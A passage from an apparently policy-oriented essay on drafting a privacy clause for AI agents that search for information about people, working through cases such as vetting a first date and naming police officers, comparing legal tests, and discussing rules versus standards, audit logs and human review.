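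Another user wants the agent to find everything it can about a man before their first date. He has no relevant public role, and the request for everything fails line 5 because the user doesn't need his salary, his former girlfriends or his parents' address to stay safe. The agent can check whether the name, photograph and job he gave belong to the same person, and look for convictions for violence. A recent conviction for assaulting a partner would pass the weighing in line 8, but a shoplifting conviction from 2009 wouldn't.

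The agent might still attribute someone else's conviction to him despite line 9, and he would never learn why his date canceled. A clean result could also do harm, because many abusive people have no convictions. The agent should say so when it reports finding nothing.

Finally, a reporter asks for a list of the police officers named in complaints against a city's force. It doesn't matter whether the user really is a reporter, because the public interest lies in how officers use their powers. Line 4 covers official conduct, and line 5 counts for less than usual because the task can't be done without collecting the complaints. The agent leaves out home addresses. Complaints that nobody has upheld are harder to handle, and they fall under line 8. A reasonable answer would name officers where an investigator or court upheld the complaint and use a code for each of the others, so the reporter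 could still see whether 40 complaints concern 40 officers or four.

If the force investigates itself and upholds almost no complaints, that answer withholds the names that matter most. Michael Ray had a similar problem when the State Department was the main source on its own monitoring in Haiti. An outside audit criticizing the force's investigations could favor disclosure, but two runs of the same model might treat the audit differently. The draft also fails to cover a reporter who already has the complaint files and only wants them sorted. Replacing names with codes is pointless in that case, so the clause needs an eleventh line, like the exception in OpenAI (2025) for material that the user supplies.

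The next table gives the likely answers under three of the legal tests. The assumed holder of the information is a government office covered by the relevant law, except in the last column, where it is a motor vehicle department or credit bureau.

| Request | Draft clause | FOIA | British test | Permitted-purpose laws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contractor's arrests and address | Relevant rulings and convictions, business address | Refuse both | Refuse the arrests, probably refuse the address | No listed purpose for the address; a background report if he agrees in writing |
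| Ex-partner's address | Refuse, explain other routes | Refuse | Probably refuse, since a release is to the world | Allow, because serving papers is a listed purpose |
| Scientist's published email | Give it | Probably release, since little privacy is at stake | Release | Not covered |
| Mayor's private phone | Office number only | Refuse | Refuse, because the office number is enough | Refuse |
| Profile of a first date | Identity check, serious violent convictions | Refuse | Refuse most of it, including convictions | Refuse without the date's consent |
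| Officers named in complaints | Names if upheld, codes for the rest | Depends on rank and on evidence of misconduct | Probably names only if upheld | No listed purpose for publishing names |

Only the permitted-purpose laws would let an honest user get the ex-partner's address, and dishonest users face fines and lawsuits under those laws. The draft allows more disclosure of relevant convictions than any of the three legal tests. That allowance is debatable, and a developer operating in Britain might have to remove it because British rules on criminal offense data are strict.

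### Does the law transfer?

FOIA counts only a narrow public interest, which doesn't suit users' private aims. This is a valid objection to copying the 1989 procedure unchanged, because the U.S. Department of Justice's four steps would rule out most of the six requests before any interests were weighed.

The draft avoids the problem by taking its idea of a worthwhile interest from Britain. It keeps the parts of FOIA that work without the narrow definition, such as the extra protection for compiled records and the release of part of a file. The drawback is that almost any purpose now carries some weight, so most of the limits have to come from lines 5 and 6, which tell the model to consider what the purpose requires.

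A harder objection to answer is that an agent lacks the records, time and judges that agencies have. It works only from what its searches return, so it may find a report of an arrest and miss the later report that prosecutors dropped the charge.

Two measures partly answer these objections. The developer can work through common requests in advance, and the agent can treat gaps in what it found as a reason to withhold, so that an arrest with no known outcome isn't mistaken for a conviction. But no clause can replace a judge, which is a good reason to use line 8 for as few requests as possible.

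The draft is too strict about some facts, because an agent answers one person and a FOIA release goes to everyone. Embarrassment grows with the size of the audience, so telling one homeowner about a conviction does the contractor much less harm than publishing it. But physical danger hardly depends on the size of the audience. The man who killed Amy Boyer needed her work address only for himself. An agent can therefore disclose convictions, debts and upheld complaints somewhat more freely than an official can, but not addresses and routines.

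The last objection is that a refused user will simply go to a data broker. Some will. Let *s* be the share of honest users who get the fact elsewhere after a refusal, and *t* the share of dangerous ones. With *p*, *b* and *h* as in the earlier break-even calculation (the fraction of requesters who are dangerous, the value of an honest answer and the harm from a dangerous one), refusing does more good than harm when

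(1 − *t*)*ph* > (1 − *s*)(1 − *p*)*b*.

If *s* and *t* are equal, they cancel, so the broker makes the agent's decision matter less but doesn't change which decision is better. The objection holds only if dangerous people are more persistent than honest ones. Suppose half of the honest users find the fact elsewhere and nine-tenths of the dangerous ones do. If *h* is 1,000 times *b*, the break-even share of dangerous users rises from about 0.1 percent to about 0.5 percent, so the agent should answer more often.

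Such persistence is plausible, since Liam Youens placed five orders to find one woman. But a broker charges money, keeps a record of the payment and, in New Hampshire at least, owes reasonable care to the person being searched for. Sending a dangerous user to a broker is still better than giving the same answer for free, although the difference is smaller than it should be because brokers have a poor record of checking their customers.

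### What to fix in advance

In *Rules Versus Standards*, the legal scholar Louis Kaplow (1992) considers when a law should be a rule by comparing the effort that rules and standards require. A rule usually takes more effort to write, because somebody has to work out the answer beforehand. A standard usually takes more effort to use, because both the people acting under it and whoever judges them later have to work out what it requires.

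If a rule takes *R* more work to write than a standard and saves *c* work each time somebody applies it, the rule takes less work overall once there are more than *R*/*c* cases. Requests for home addresses are common and come in a few familiar forms, so line 2 is worth a great deal of a developer's work. Requests like the one about police complaints are rarer and differ in ways that are hard to foresee, so it makes sense to leave more of them to judgment.

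A model, though, can apply a standard in seconds, while a FOIA officer may spend hours. The problem with giving a model a standard is inconsistency, since models have changed their own labels on the same documents from one attempt to the next. Such errors are easy to make and mostly harm the subject, who can't see them. So *c* should include the harm from inconsistent answers as well as the time saved, which strengthens the case for rules.

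Kaplow also argues that people are more likely to follow the law when they can easily find out how it applies to them. An honest user who reads line 2 knows to ask for a business address, but a dishonest user can read it too. If the published rule were "give the address to anyone who says they need to serve court papers", people would mainly learn from it what to say to get an address.

A developer should therefore write fixed rules that depend on facts available to the model, such as whether the user wants a home address or whether a charge led to a conviction. It should avoid fixed exceptions that depend on a user's unchecked story. That story should be checked somewhere else, as line 2 requires. Using a standard alone wouldn't solve this, because a user can also lie to a model that weighs interests.

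A fixed rule can also be detailed. In *General Characteristics of Rules*, Kaplow (2012) separates how detailed a command is from when somebody supplies the detail. "Never give out a home address" is a simple rule. "Give it to a verified law firm with an open case, for delivering papers in that case" is a complicated one, but its content is still settled before anybody asks. "Be reasonable" is a simple standard, and line 8 is a more complicated one. Much of the complaint that rules are blunt applies only to simple rules. A more detailed rule takes longer to draft and is harder to apply, but it can still avoid open-ended weighing.

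On this basis, lines 1 to 3, line 10, and the choice of which side wins a tie in line 8 should be fixed rules. How old a conviction must be before it stops mattering could be either fixed or left to judgment. A table of offenses and years would be easy to apply and would treat people alike, but the English case of the two businessmen showed that much can depend on whether someone is still in the same trade. A sensible compromise is to use a fixed period for minor offenses and judgment for serious ones.

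In Kaplow's account, a standard gets its content after people act, when somebody decides whether what they did was acceptable. Nobody may ever make that decision for line 8. OpenAI compares its specification to a constitution, which needs case law to settle what its drafters didn't foresee. To get the same benefit, a developer needs people to review some of the answers, decide which were right, and publish the results as examples. Over time, many of the hard cases would turn into rules.

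### What has to sit outside the model

Preventing several of the bad results above requires controls outside the model. Only the developer can notice a thousand requests for one scientist's email address or verify that a law firm exists.

Both jobs need logs. A useful log would record the request, the searches, the facts the agent found and the ones it passed on. But such a log is also a file on the contractor and the homeowner. Jenkins and colleagues call this a paradox, because the records that make an agent accountable can become surveillance. They suggest layered audit trails, access based on a person's job, and different retention periods for routine data and for evidence.

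For lookups, the outer layer might hold only a code for the subject, a code for the user and the type of fact, which is enough to count repeated requests. Staff would open the full conversation only after a complaint or an alarming pattern. They would need to delete even the codes soon, since a blackmailer could use a list of who has been asking about whom.

A standing objection by the subject is hard to build. The developer could block the contractor's address rather than his name. The contractor would prove his identity and address, and a filter would then stop any answer that links his name to that address, whichever page it came from. The filter would miss descriptions such as "the house opposite the school", and the developer would hold a list of people who have reason to hide. The list would need about as much protection as anything the developer has, even if the addresses were scrambled,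 because a thief could scramble every address in the country the same way and look for matches.

Human review is the only one of these measures that can catch a routine mistake about an ordinary person, because most subjects will never know to object. Jenkins and colleagues say that for oversight to be real, a reviewer needs the power to intervene, enough information to understand what happened, the authority to act, and a procedure for passing on or correcting a decision. A contractor paid to mark finished answers as good or bad would lack most of these. The reviewer should see the searches as well as the answer, and someone should have to respond when reviewers keep finding the same fault in a line of the clause.

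Complaints would show reviewers mostly refusals, so they should also draw a random sample of answers in which the agent disclosed something about a private person. For a few of these, a second reviewer could argue the side of the absent person, such as the contractor, before anyone decides, though this would be slow and would cover only a tiny share of requests.
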